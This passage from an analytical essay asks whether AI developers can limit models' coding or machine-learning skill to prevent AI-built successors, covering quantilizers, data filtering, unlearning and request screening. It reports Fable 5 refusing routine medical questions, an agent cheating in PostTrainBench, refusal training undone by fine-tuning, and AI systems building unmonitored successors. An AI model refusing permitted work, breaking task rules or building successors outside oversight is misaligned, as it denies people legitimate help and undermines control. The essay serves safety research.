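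Much of that language comes from the section on risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing treats the company's reliance on its own technology to produce future models as a vulnerability. A model could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build, and those flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* also reports a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

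A company probably wouldn't describe its reliance on AI-built AI as a danger to shareholders if it used AI only in minor parts of its research. Being listed as a risk is weak evidence by itself, though, because lawyers put many remote dangers into a prospectus. The filing also can't show why Anthropic began training its models for coding years earlier. Daily Sabah credits that early focus with bringing in a steady stream of business customers, and attracting them would have been a sufficient reason to train for coding.

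One way to tell the motives apart is to look for effort on skills that few outsiders would pay for. Examples include Anthropic's test of speeding up training code and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has also written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

Investors now pay for this skill directly. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to have AI develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", and Inherent, which also pursues recursive self-improvement, raised $50 million. Ricursive, which makes AI tools for designing AI chips, raised $300 million. The total of $1 billion is small next to Anthropic's revenue but large for companies that don't need to sell any routine software.

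It seems likely that customers gave companies their first strong reason to train models for coding, and that research has since become another. If so, companies would continue this training even if they made no money from selling code, because they would still want models that could do their own engineering.

### Coding revenue buys computing

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $1.60 on it for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and 48 cents in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Its total computing spending still rose, from about $7.3 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion in those six months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the change as revenue now outpacing computing.

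Customers have paid for more of Anthropic's costs than its huge funding rounds suggest. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used about $9.4 billion of investors' money, as thezvi notes. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was $21.3 billion, more than twice as much. If about half of that came from coding, programmers and their employers have covered about as much of Anthropic's costs as its investors have.

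That balance may not last. The amended prospectus lists $895 billion in commitments through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth. That is about $112 billion a year for the next four years, while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic will need much higher sales or much more outside funding, and rapid sales growth persuades investors to provide that funding.

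Serving customers can also take computing away from research. According to Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says in a video for investors that the company trains and serves Claude on the same four families of chips. A chip being used to serve a customer can't train the next model at the same time. Coding sales therefore help research only if they pay for more computing than they use, and the company's recent accounts suggest that they now do.

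This explanation is incomplete because revenue from any source can buy GPUs. Consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT also pay for computing, and if office work earned more than coding, it could fund the next model too. Coding revenue explains how a profitable skill finances successors, but not why the same skill is useful for building them.

### Do all skills rise together?

A simpler answer may be that better models are better at nearly everything. Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and call the common element a general factor. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single general component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in publicly available models' scores on standard tests of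 knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the same idea. It gives each model $m$ one number for ability, $C_m$, and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and predicts the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The formula works fairly well without a separate term for coding ability.

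This looks like bad news for anyone who wants to remove one skill and keep the others. But even a strong general factor leaves more room than one might think. Suppose that ordinary coding and machine-learning engineering each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Knowing how well a model does ordinary coding would explain $0.81^2 \approx 66\%$ of the variation in its machine-learning engineering and leave the other 34% unexplained. (These are illustrative numbers.)

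The samples also make the skills look more dependent on each other than they are. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Similarly, newer language models tend to have more computing power, more data and better training of every kind than older ones, so their skills would rise together even if each came from a separate part of the training. Nearly all of these models also come from companies that wanted them to be good at everything, so the scores are weak evidence of what would happen if a company tried to hold one skill back.

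When developers make different choices, their models' benchmark results show different strengths. Ruan and colleagues included several models trained mainly on code, and one of the smaller components in their analysis mostly reflected programming. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI looked for the largest pattern left in the scores after accounting for general ability. It found that some models, most clearly Anthropic's, were strong at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics.

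None of this helps much with capping a model's coding ability. That would require a model that is weak at programming and strong elsewhere, the opposite of a code-heavy model. These analyses also don't separate machine-learning engineering from other programming, the distinction that matters most here. They leave open whether training could separate the two skills, which people have only begun to try.

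### An accident of timing?

The opposing view is that the overlap is much smaller than it looks, because most commercial programming has nothing to do with machine learning. A payroll engineer needs to know tax rules and holiday pay, and a web designer needs a sense of what looks right on a phone, but neither has to know what a healthy loss curve looks like. On this view, coding came first because the internet was full of free code, tests could serve as rewards, and the people building the models happened to be programmers. If medical scans had been the easiest thing to train on, hospitals might be the industry's best customers, and engineers at AI companies would still be writing most of the code themselves.

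This account explains the timing well but is less convincing about the skills themselves. An agent that fixes payroll software for three hours has to keep track of a large body of code, notice when its own change has broken something, and recover. Those abilities are also useful in a training run, and are probably much harder to teach than the rules on holiday pay. The opposing view would be strongest if customers mainly paid for simple programs, but spending is concentrated among a small group of very heavy users. Their work may be closer to running a large training job than to building web forms, although there are no public figures on what they do.

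If the two skills coincide mainly because code is easy to check, the overlap could fade. AI developers are looking for ways to reward work that tests can't grade, for example by having another model score it against written criteria. As these methods improve, legal and office work should catch up with coding. Anthropic seems to expect this. According to Cabot Wealth, it tells investors that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. Writing software is only part of that. If other work does catch up, a cap on coding would cost a developer a smaller share of its revenue.

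The same methods would also help with research judgement. A model that learned from such rewards to spot a weak argument in a business plan might also get better at spotting one in a proposal for an experiment. So even if another skill came to earn more than coding, that skill could also be useful for building successors.

The other links between the two skills are harder to break. AI systems will remain software for the foreseeable future, so strong programmers will have a head start in building them. And as long as AI companies compete on speed, a company that limits its models' coding ability slows its own research as well as losing revenue. It might accept the lost revenue if its other products sold well, but its engineers would still have to go back to writing code themselves while its rivals' engineers used AI.

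## Is mild optimization enough when the job itself is to build optimizers?

A developer that wants to keep selling coding skill could leave the skill intact and restrict how the system uses it. The most precise such proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described in a 2016 workshop paper. It has a mathematical guarantee that covers every kind of harm, including building a dangerous successor. The guarantee is only as good as the behavior the system starts from, which is a problem if that behavior already includes training models every day.

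### A random draw from the best few

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a score and a fraction. The *base distribution* $\gamma$ gives each available action $a$ a probability $\gamma(a)$, such as the probability that a human engineer would take it. The score is the action's expected utility. The fraction $q$, between 0 and 1, sets how selective the system is. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. It therefore takes action $a$ with probability

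$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to $\gamma$.)

Suppose 10,000 engineers each write a faster version of a payroll program, and the fastest version is fastest because it skips the tax calculation. A maximizer that chose by speed alone would pick that version. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the fastest 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the broken version.

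Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designers have thought of it. Taylor's bound is that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The proof takes two lines. By definition, $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

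With $q = 0.1$ the quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. Nobody has to list what could go wrong, as long as things rarely go wrong when people act in their usual way. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) also restates Taylor's result that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score among all strategies that never multiply an action's probability by more than $1/q$.

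A simple way to approximate a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is to draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the best. The same bound holds, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its base probability.

Developers already do something that looks similar when they post-train a language model with reinforcement learning. They often penalize the model for moving away from its earlier version, as measured by KL divergence, which also appears in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. But this penalty is a poor substitute for the limit on every single action that Taylor's proof uses, because KL divergence is an average over everything the model does and can permit a huge increase in one rare behavior. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes it at most once in 10,000 choices.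 A system equally far from the base by KL divergence could take it in about 38% of choices. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how a KL penalty fails when a few rare answers have enormous scores, and proposes a stricter measure of distance.

### When training models is routine

Taylor's theorem is about actions and costs in general, so applying it to coding agents is an inference. We can test that inference on two examples, both with $q = 0.01$.

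In the first, a system does office work and its base distribution comes from office workers. Suppose they build a harmful optimizer once in 10,000 actions, which is surely far too high. If those actions have a cost of 1 and all others 0, the expected cost is the probability of building one. The bound is then $100 \times 1/10{,}000$, or one in 100. The quantilizer reaches this bound only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1% by score. That could well happen, since an optimizer that pursues the score without restraint is likely to score well.

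The second system does machine-learning engineering. One in 20 of the engineers' actions starts a training run, and so builds an optimizer. The bound on how often the system does this is $100 \times 1/20 = 5$, which is no limit at all, since a probability can't be higher than 1. The best 1% of actions could all be training runs. In general, the bound on any kind of action stops being a limit once the engineers' own rate of taking it reaches $q$.

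This matters for MIRI's answer to the successor problem, which is that maximizing may be an effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if its base distribution treats doing so as bizarre. Delegating a decision to a newly trained model is fairly bizarre for an office worker, but it is a large part of a machine-learning engineer's job.

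The second calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every training run as harmful. Most runs produce something harmless, such as a spam filter. If one run in 1,000 produced a harmful optimizer, the base rate of harm would be one action in 20,000, and the bound would be one in 200. The system could train models constantly and still rarely train a dangerous one. So routine optimizer-building doesn't defeat the guarantee by itself. The guarantee depends on how often such runs are harmful in the base distribution.

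That rate is hard to establish. If somebody checked 60,000 of the engineers' actions, including 3,000 training runs, and found no harm, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 20,000. This would justify the bound of one in 200 for each choice. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require checking about 300 million actions and finding no harm, and the checker would have to be able to recognize harm in each case.

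Even a perfect safety record might not carry over to a more skilled system. Engineers' past training runs may have been harmless mainly because the resulting models were weak, and the same command can have a very different result when the starting model is stronger. The cost in Taylor's theorem is the cost of an action in the situation where the system takes it, so a safety record from other conditions doesn't establish that cost.

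How the designers describe an action also matters. If an action is a complete piece of code that an engineer might have written, the engineer's skill limits the result. But if an action is "train a model that sets prices", a skilled system can choose it exactly as often as the engineers do and still carry it out much better, so the resulting models would be unlike those the engineers would build.

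Nobody has the true distribution of engineers' actions, so the base distribution would probably come from a language model that imitates them, and it would include the model's own habits. In PostTrainBench, for example, the judge flagged one in seven of Claude Opus 4.6's runs for breaking the rules. If a developer used that behavior as the base distribution and test scores as the utility, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cheat every time without violating the bound.

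Carey lists other conditions under which quantilizing makes sense. People must express everything important either in the score or in the behavior the system learns from. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough. The effects the score misses must be mostly harms, because the bound doesn't cover lost benefits. For instance, engineers sometimes discover a safety technique while working on something else, and a system that selects for fast results might no longer make such discoveries. Carey concluded that the case for using quantilizers on realistic tasks was still open and needed experiments.

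### Many choices in a row

The bound above applies to one choice, but a coding agent makes hundreds in a single job. Suppose a harmful successor requires three steps: giving a model a crude score to maximize, letting it run without a time limit, and switching off the program that monitors it. If engineers take each step in one of 100 comparable choices, independently of the others, they take all three in about one in a million jobs.

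If engineers would stumble into a disaster once in a million jobs, a system that makes one random draw from the best 1% of complete plans has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. If the system quantilizes each of the three steps separately, the factor rises from 100 to $100^3$, or a million, and the bound is 1. This worst case can happen if each harmful step has the highest score at its stage, because that step then makes up the whole of the best 1% and the system takes it every time.

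For $n$ separate choices the factor is $(1/q)^n$, which grows quickly even when each choice is very mild. If a system discards only the worst tenth of its options each time, $q = 0.9$ and the factor over 100 choices is about 38,000. The risk grows more slowly if a single bad choice can cause the harm by itself, because the bounds then add instead of multiplying. Ten choices with a bound of one in 200 each give a total risk of at most one in 20. But building an AI system usually takes many steps, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

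The developer could keep the total factor at 100 by dividing it among the choices. The agents in the Athanor campaign ran 500 jobs. If a system made one choice per job, each choice would have to use

$$q = 0.01^{1/500} \approx 0.991,$$

so the system could discard only the worst 0.9% of its options each time. That would remove some blunders but would otherwise be close to plain imitation.

Another solution is to draw once for the whole project, from complete policies that specify how to respond to every result. This avoids the compounding, but the system then has to evaluate whole projects in advance, and it can gain at most the difference between a typical engineering project and the best one in 100. Customers who pay for long, difficult coding jobs may want more than that.

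### Would a quantilizer build something milder than a maximizer?

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* states and tries to answer an objection to agents that sometimes pick a lower-scoring action at random. The objection, which resembles Armstrong's to satisficers, is that such an agent could raise its expected score by rewriting itself as a maximizer. By this argument, no such agent can be *reflectively stable*, which means having no incentive to replace its own way of deciding.

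The answer is to give the agent a different kind of objective. It doesn't trust its score $U$ completely, and considers every possible true utility $V$ whose average distance from $U$ is small under the base distribution:

$$\sum_a \gamma(a)\,|U(a) - V(a)| \ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

It then judges each strategy by the worst $V$ in that set. (An objective of this kind is an *infrafunction*.)

For example, suppose there are 100 plans with a base probability of 0.01 each. The best plan scores 10, the best ten score 9 on average, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If all the error falls on one plan, that plan's score can be wrong by $0.05/0.01 = 5$. An agent that always takes the best plan may end up with only 5. An agent that picks at random from the best ten has at most a one in ten chance of choosing the plan with the error, so it can expect at least $9 - 0.5 = 8.5$. Randomizing is now the better strategy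 by the agent's own standard, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself.

This removes the incentive to self-modify, but an agent can keep its own decision rule and still train an unrestrained model because somebody asked for one. A commenter on the post used a stricter definition of reflective stability that covers this case, under which the agent almost never follows a plan that gets around its own restraint, for example by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize. The commenter argued that an ordinary quantilizer already has this property if the inequality above holds. If a policy builds an optimizer that scores well on $U$ but has a terrible true result, the gap between $U$ and $V$ is large for that policy. The average gap can then be small only if the policy has a very low base probability, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it.

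The argument is valid, but it assumes most of what a developer would need to show. For a base distribution of engineers, the inequality means that they almost never build optimizers whose true results are far worse than their scores. How often they do is the rate of harm that was hard to measure above. The commenter saw this difficulty too, and wrote that simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest. Among the highest-scoring policies, there will then always be a region where policies that create optimizers have most of the probability.

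Another participant in the discussion could see no reason for a quantilizer to prefer building other quantilizers if people build them and unrestrained optimizers equally often. If the unrestrained optimizers score higher, the quantilizer will usually build those. The first commenter also doubted that anybody could learn that a base distribution is safe without running it many times, including its most dangerous behaviors. A possible workaround is to draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and have the agent assume the worst about anything outside them, but the purpose of a system that trains new models is often to produce unfamiliar results.

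### Learning the base distribution

If nobody can write down a safe base distribution, perhaps an AI system could learn one. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, proposed this in 2018 and called it recursive quantilization. Learning a safe distribution requires a search, which could go wrong like any other, so the system quantilizes that search too. To do so, it needs a safe distribution over distributions, which it also has to learn, and so on. The system starts with very broad assumptions, hardly optimizes, and asks people questions until it knows more.

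The proposal assumes that people can give useful answers at these higher levels. Judging a plan is already hard, and to judge a distribution they would have to look at a representative sample of its plans and check its code for signs that it is itself optimizing for something else. Demski thought this would take a massive advance in methods for inspecting AI systems.

His later version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, makes the connection with successors explicit, because it is a mild optimizer whose whole job is to build new AI systems. People supply the distribution and the score for the first round. In each later round, one system from the previous round proposes a safe distribution over possible new systems, another proposes a way to score them, and the process quantilizes to select the next systems.

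Demski found two problems with it. First, if the safe distribution has a probability $p$ of catastrophe, one round has a risk of at most $p/q$, but the total bound grows without limit as the process repeats. A bound of one in 1,000 per round adds up to 1 after 1,000 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. Second, a poor scoring system chosen at random in one round can select worse systems in the next, which then propose the scores for later rounds, and nothing in the process corrects the drift.

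The total risk may stay limited if each round gets better at detecting catastrophes. Demski suggested requiring every new system to halve the risk, although he hadn't worked out how the risks would accumulate. If the first round has a risk of one in 1,000 and each later round has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below one in 500 however many rounds there are. But the earlier systems would estimate the risk, so a single bad estimate could undermine every later round. He also suggested starting from a trusted system and sampling only small changes to it. This works only if harmful changes are rare near a good system, and he admitted that one altered answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe later. By the time he wrote the follow-up, he had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

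### Why add a cap?

The commenter's argument assumes the base distribution is already safe, and Demski's proposal requires people or AI systems that can recognize a safe one. A capability cap is a further safeguard because it directly lowers the rate of harm in the base distribution.

Suppose a cap on skill is added to the system whose base distribution starts a training run in one action out of 20, and 99 of every 100 such runs then fail to produce a working optimizer. Only one action in 2,000 now builds one, and the bound with $q = 0.01$ falls from 5 to 0.05. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of what share of optimizers is harmful. The successful runs will tend to rank highest, but the bound's factor of 100 already covers the worst possible selection. The bound still applies only to a single choice, so a long job would need a much stricter cap.

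However, the cap also makes the harmless training runs fail. A company would have no use for this system as a machine-learning engineer, so a cap of this kind makes sense only for systems with a different job.

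## Can a system be good at other work, or at ordinary software, and bad at machine learning?

A system that drafts contracts or maintains a payroll program doesn't need to know how to train models, so its developer could try to build it without that skill. A narrow limit would remove only machine-learning engineering, and if it worked, the developer could still sell most of its coding products. A broad limit would remove all programming.

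### A training program in fifteen lines

The simplified program below trains a small language model. The comments mark which lines require knowledge of machine learning and which any programmer could write.

```python
 1  data = {"web": load("web.bin"), "code": load("code.bin")}  # any programmer
 2  mixture = {"web": 0.8, "code": 0.2}                        # machine learning
 3  model = Transformer(layers=12, width=768)                  # machine learning
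 4  updater = AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=0.0003)             # machine learning
 5  for step in range(100_000):                                # any programmer
 6      inputs, targets = draw_batch(data, mixture)            # any programmer
 7      predictions = model(inputs)                            # any programmer
 8      loss = cross_entropy(predictions, targets)             # machine learning
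 9      loss.backward()                                        # machine learning
10      average_across_machines(model)                         # any programmer
11      updater.step()                                         # machine learning
12      updater.zero_grad()                                    # machine learning
13      if step % 1000 == 0:                                   # any programmer
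14          save(model, step)                                  # any programmer
15          print(step, loss.item())                           # any programmer
```

The ordinary lines open files, repeat a block of instructions, call a function, save the results and print a progress report. Line 6 draws texts at random in fixed proportions, as a program might pick songs for a radio station. Line 10 matters only when several machines share the work. Each machine has processed different texts, and the line averages their results to keep the copies of the model identical. Weather-forecasting programs also combine numbers from many machines, and the engineers who keep them running don't need to know what the numbers mean.

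Of the seven lines that belong to machine learning, line 2 sets the data mixture and line 3 the size of the model. Line 8 computes the loss, or prediction error, and line 9 works out the *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Line 11 then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

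where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size, which line 4 sets to 0.0003. If the gradient for one parameter is 2, the step lowers that parameter by 0.0006. (AdamW, the method in line 4, also adjusts the step for each parameter.) Line 12 clears the old gradients before the next round. Programmers call this updating routine an "optimizer", and it is one in the broader sense too.

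This layer takes very little code. The lines call free libraries, and published recipes suggest values for the numbers. The harder part is noticing when the program runs but the model learns the wrong thing. Suppose a mistake in line 6 makes the targets identical to the inputs, when they should be the tokens that come next. The model then only has to copy what it sees, and the loss drops almost to zero. A payroll programmer might take this for success, but a machine-learning engineer knows that no model predicts text that well and looks for the error. A narrow limit would have to remove this knowledge but keep the general habit of distrusting surprising results, which payroll work also requires.

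Even in theory, the boundary between machine learning and ordinary software is hard to draw. The update rule in line 11 can also fit a spam filter or a shop's forecast of umbrella sales, so a model that couldn't write lines 8 to 12 would be useless for those jobs too. The cheapest kind of successor, an existing model in a scaffold, needs none of the seven lines, so a narrow limit would at best stop a system from training a successor, and the system could still assemble one.

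### Leaving the subject out of the training data

The most thorough way to make a model bad at a subject is to never teach it that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying how they filtered out that text.

A language model listed suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless, so it removed only 5% there. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

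The test questions covered knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple choice was a poor test, because always picking the longest answer got 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

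The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It soon stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge.

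But filtering did not stop models from using the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and put the relevant summary in the prompt with each question. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking mostly did not, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with summaries in the prompt.

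This success with facts is unlikely to carry over to machine-learning skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had not produced reliably safer models, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to produce it. A filter could remove precise knowledge such as the formula behind AdamW, but not the skill of debugging, which a model can learn from almost any repaired program on the internet.

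Relearning would also be much easier. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can afford this can afford more, and expect the main obstacle to be finding good data. The documents and test questions they used, which cover dangerous subjects besides biology, cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody would need to pay for data on machine learning, since textbooks, research papers and complete training programs such as nanoGPT are free.

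The open-book result is an even bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a person can look up a dangerous fact, a model that looks it up adds little to the danger. This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but a coding agent can look up the instructions and then do the work itself. A tutorial on training models takes up a few thousand tokens, and Anthropic tests its models with prompts of up to a million. Lim and colleagues' agent already knew machine learning, and it improved when given a library of training know-how and other help. We don't know how well an agent that had never seen machine learning would do with such a library. It would probably write the fifteen lines correctly but be slow to notice a suspiciously low loss.

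Some evidence suggests that filtering can remove more than a narrow set of facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, targeted the whole of medicine. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing entire documents, and it harmed other abilities less. In their largest models, the token filter caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, meaning that a developer would need about 7,000 times as much computing to reach the medical ability of an unfiltered model. The effect grew with model size.

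Filtering by token would suit code, because a filter could cut the training loop from a file and keep the payroll functions around it. But machine learning would be harder to filter out than medicine, which has its own vocabulary, because most of a training program is ordinary code. A developer would also have to leave machine-learning tasks out of the model's reinforcement learning. That is simple to do, but practice on other software would still teach the model to find faults and recover from its mistakes. No one seems to have published a test of either step on a strong coding model. My guess is that together they would make it a slow and unreliable machine-learning engineer until someone gave it the missing material.

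### Removing or blocking the skill afterwards

Developers usually want to change a model they have already trained. One approach is *unlearning*, which tries to make the model forget part of its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers misuse the term, gives a strict definition. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ the part to forget, the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained only on

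$$R = D \setminus F,$$

that is, on everything in $D$ except $F$. The model must then also lose any ability that came from $F$. If reading training programs made a model better at scientific computing in general, true unlearning would make it worse at scientific computing. A method that keeps the benefit may still be useful, but by this definition it only suppresses the skill.

Pochinkov (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding ability from language models directly. His method ranks a model's neurons by how much they matter to a chosen ability compared with everything else, then deletes the highest-ranked ones. He chose coding partly because coding data are excellent and the experiment carried little risk. This was the broad limit, on coding as a whole, and the models of the time were much weaker programmers than today's. The narrow limit, on machine-learning code alone,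 would be harder to make this way, since a neuron that helps with loops in machine-learning code presumably helps with loops in payroll programs too.

A developer could also train the model to refuse to write line 11, though it would still be able to. This training takes little effort and often stops ordinary users, but anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it to comply. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently defeat existing methods for making such safeguards resist tampering.

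The last option is to screen requests, which leaves the model unchanged. A separate program checks each request and blocks it or sends it to a weaker model. The closest thing to a real test of this on machine-learning skill began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners, but has extra safeguards. Some of these covered the development of frontier language models, including pretraining systems, training across many machines and the design of AI chips.

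At first, Fable 5 showed users no notice when these safeguards were active. It still answered, but less well. The original description, quoted by Willison, lists three methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. This was closer to a cap on skill than an ordinary refusal is, because the aim was to make a strong model bad at one subject without affecting the rest. The current edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company had apparently fixed before launch.

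Researchers were furious, mostly about the secrecy. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologized the day after the release and promised to make the safeguards visible. Fable 5 now passes a flagged request to a model from the less capable Opus class and tells the user, or blocks the request if a developer sends it through the API without setting up a fallback.

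Screening seems to have little effect on ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Pro, a hard test of repairing real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. That gap was wider because a safeguard interrupted about one in five of Fable 5's attempts and Opus 4.8 took over. These results also reflect the safeguards for hacking and biology, so they don't isolate the effect of the one for machine learning. Still, a developer can evidently block some advanced subjects and keep an excellent coding product.

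However, this doesn't make the system bad at machine learning, because the model still has the skill. Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over at launch, could do the engineering for two research projects. Anthropic also aims the safeguard narrowly. It says that most AI research should be unaffected, and its examples of blocked work don't include post-training a small open model. The safeguard's stated purpose is to avoid helping rival developers build risky systems. It was not meant to keep Claude from helping to build the next Claude, and Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for that work.

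A broader screen would catch more of the work it targets, but also more harmless work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post about the first version, says that the border between frontier development and other AI research is extremely blurry and that much safety research is close to it. Medical research is affected too. One of Anthropic's biology tests has a model predict which engineered virus shells will assemble properly, which requires both machine learning and biology. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly a leader of Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the safeguards would get in the way of AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

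Fable 5's biology screen may already have spilled over in this way. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused medical students' exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, as well as routine cases of inherited metabolic disease. Neither resembles engineering pathogens, the example Anthropic gave. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the screen caused the refusals. Screening code seems likely to be at least as hard, because a customer can ask for a function that averages a long list of numbers across 64 machines without mentioning a model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover files and search results, so they could catch some disguised requests but could also interrupt someone whose payroll project contains a training script.

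Anthropic's contract forbids using Claude to develop competing models, but this limits only what customers may do. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes terms that rule out training any AI model, then mentions using Claude Code to fine-tune an open one. Some companies ignore the contract on a much larger scale and use networks of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new technical measures have cut the amount collected by 90 to 99 percent. Those measures protect Claude's answers from copying, but they don't make Claude worse at machine learning. The contract also wouldn't bind a system that decided to build a successor for its own purposes, because that system would not be a customer.

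### A system that can't program

The broad limit removes both the training program and the payroll program, so a developer doesn't have to separate them. The developer could filter code and programming manuals out of the training data and give the model no coding practice and no way to run programs. This should be easier than removing machine learning alone, since code looks very different from prose.

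But giving up coding would also mean giving up a lot of other work, because agents often do that work by writing code. Suppose a hospital has 200,000 discharge records and wants to know which wards send patients home late. At 30 tokens per record, the model would have to read six million tokens, far more than fits in a prompt, and then add up the delays without a mistake. An agent that can program writes a few lines of code to group the records by ward and has the answer in seconds. Much office work is similar, including matching invoices to payments and updating hundreds of spreadsheets. Scientists use code to clean measurements, run simulations and draw graphs. A company that gave up coding would therefore lose more than the revenue from coding itself, which may be roughly half of the total at Anthropic.

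The developer could replace some of this with ready-made tools. For the hospital's system, human programmers might write and check a button that averages any column by any category. This would work well for common tasks, but unusual tasks require combining the tools, for example to average the delays, leaving out weekends, for each ward with more than ten beds. A system that can reliably give such instructions is already programming in English. Someone could pass its instructions to a coding agent or a person and get a working program back. To prevent this, the limit would have to weaken the system's ability to plan in precise steps, which it also needs for explaining long division or organizing a conference.

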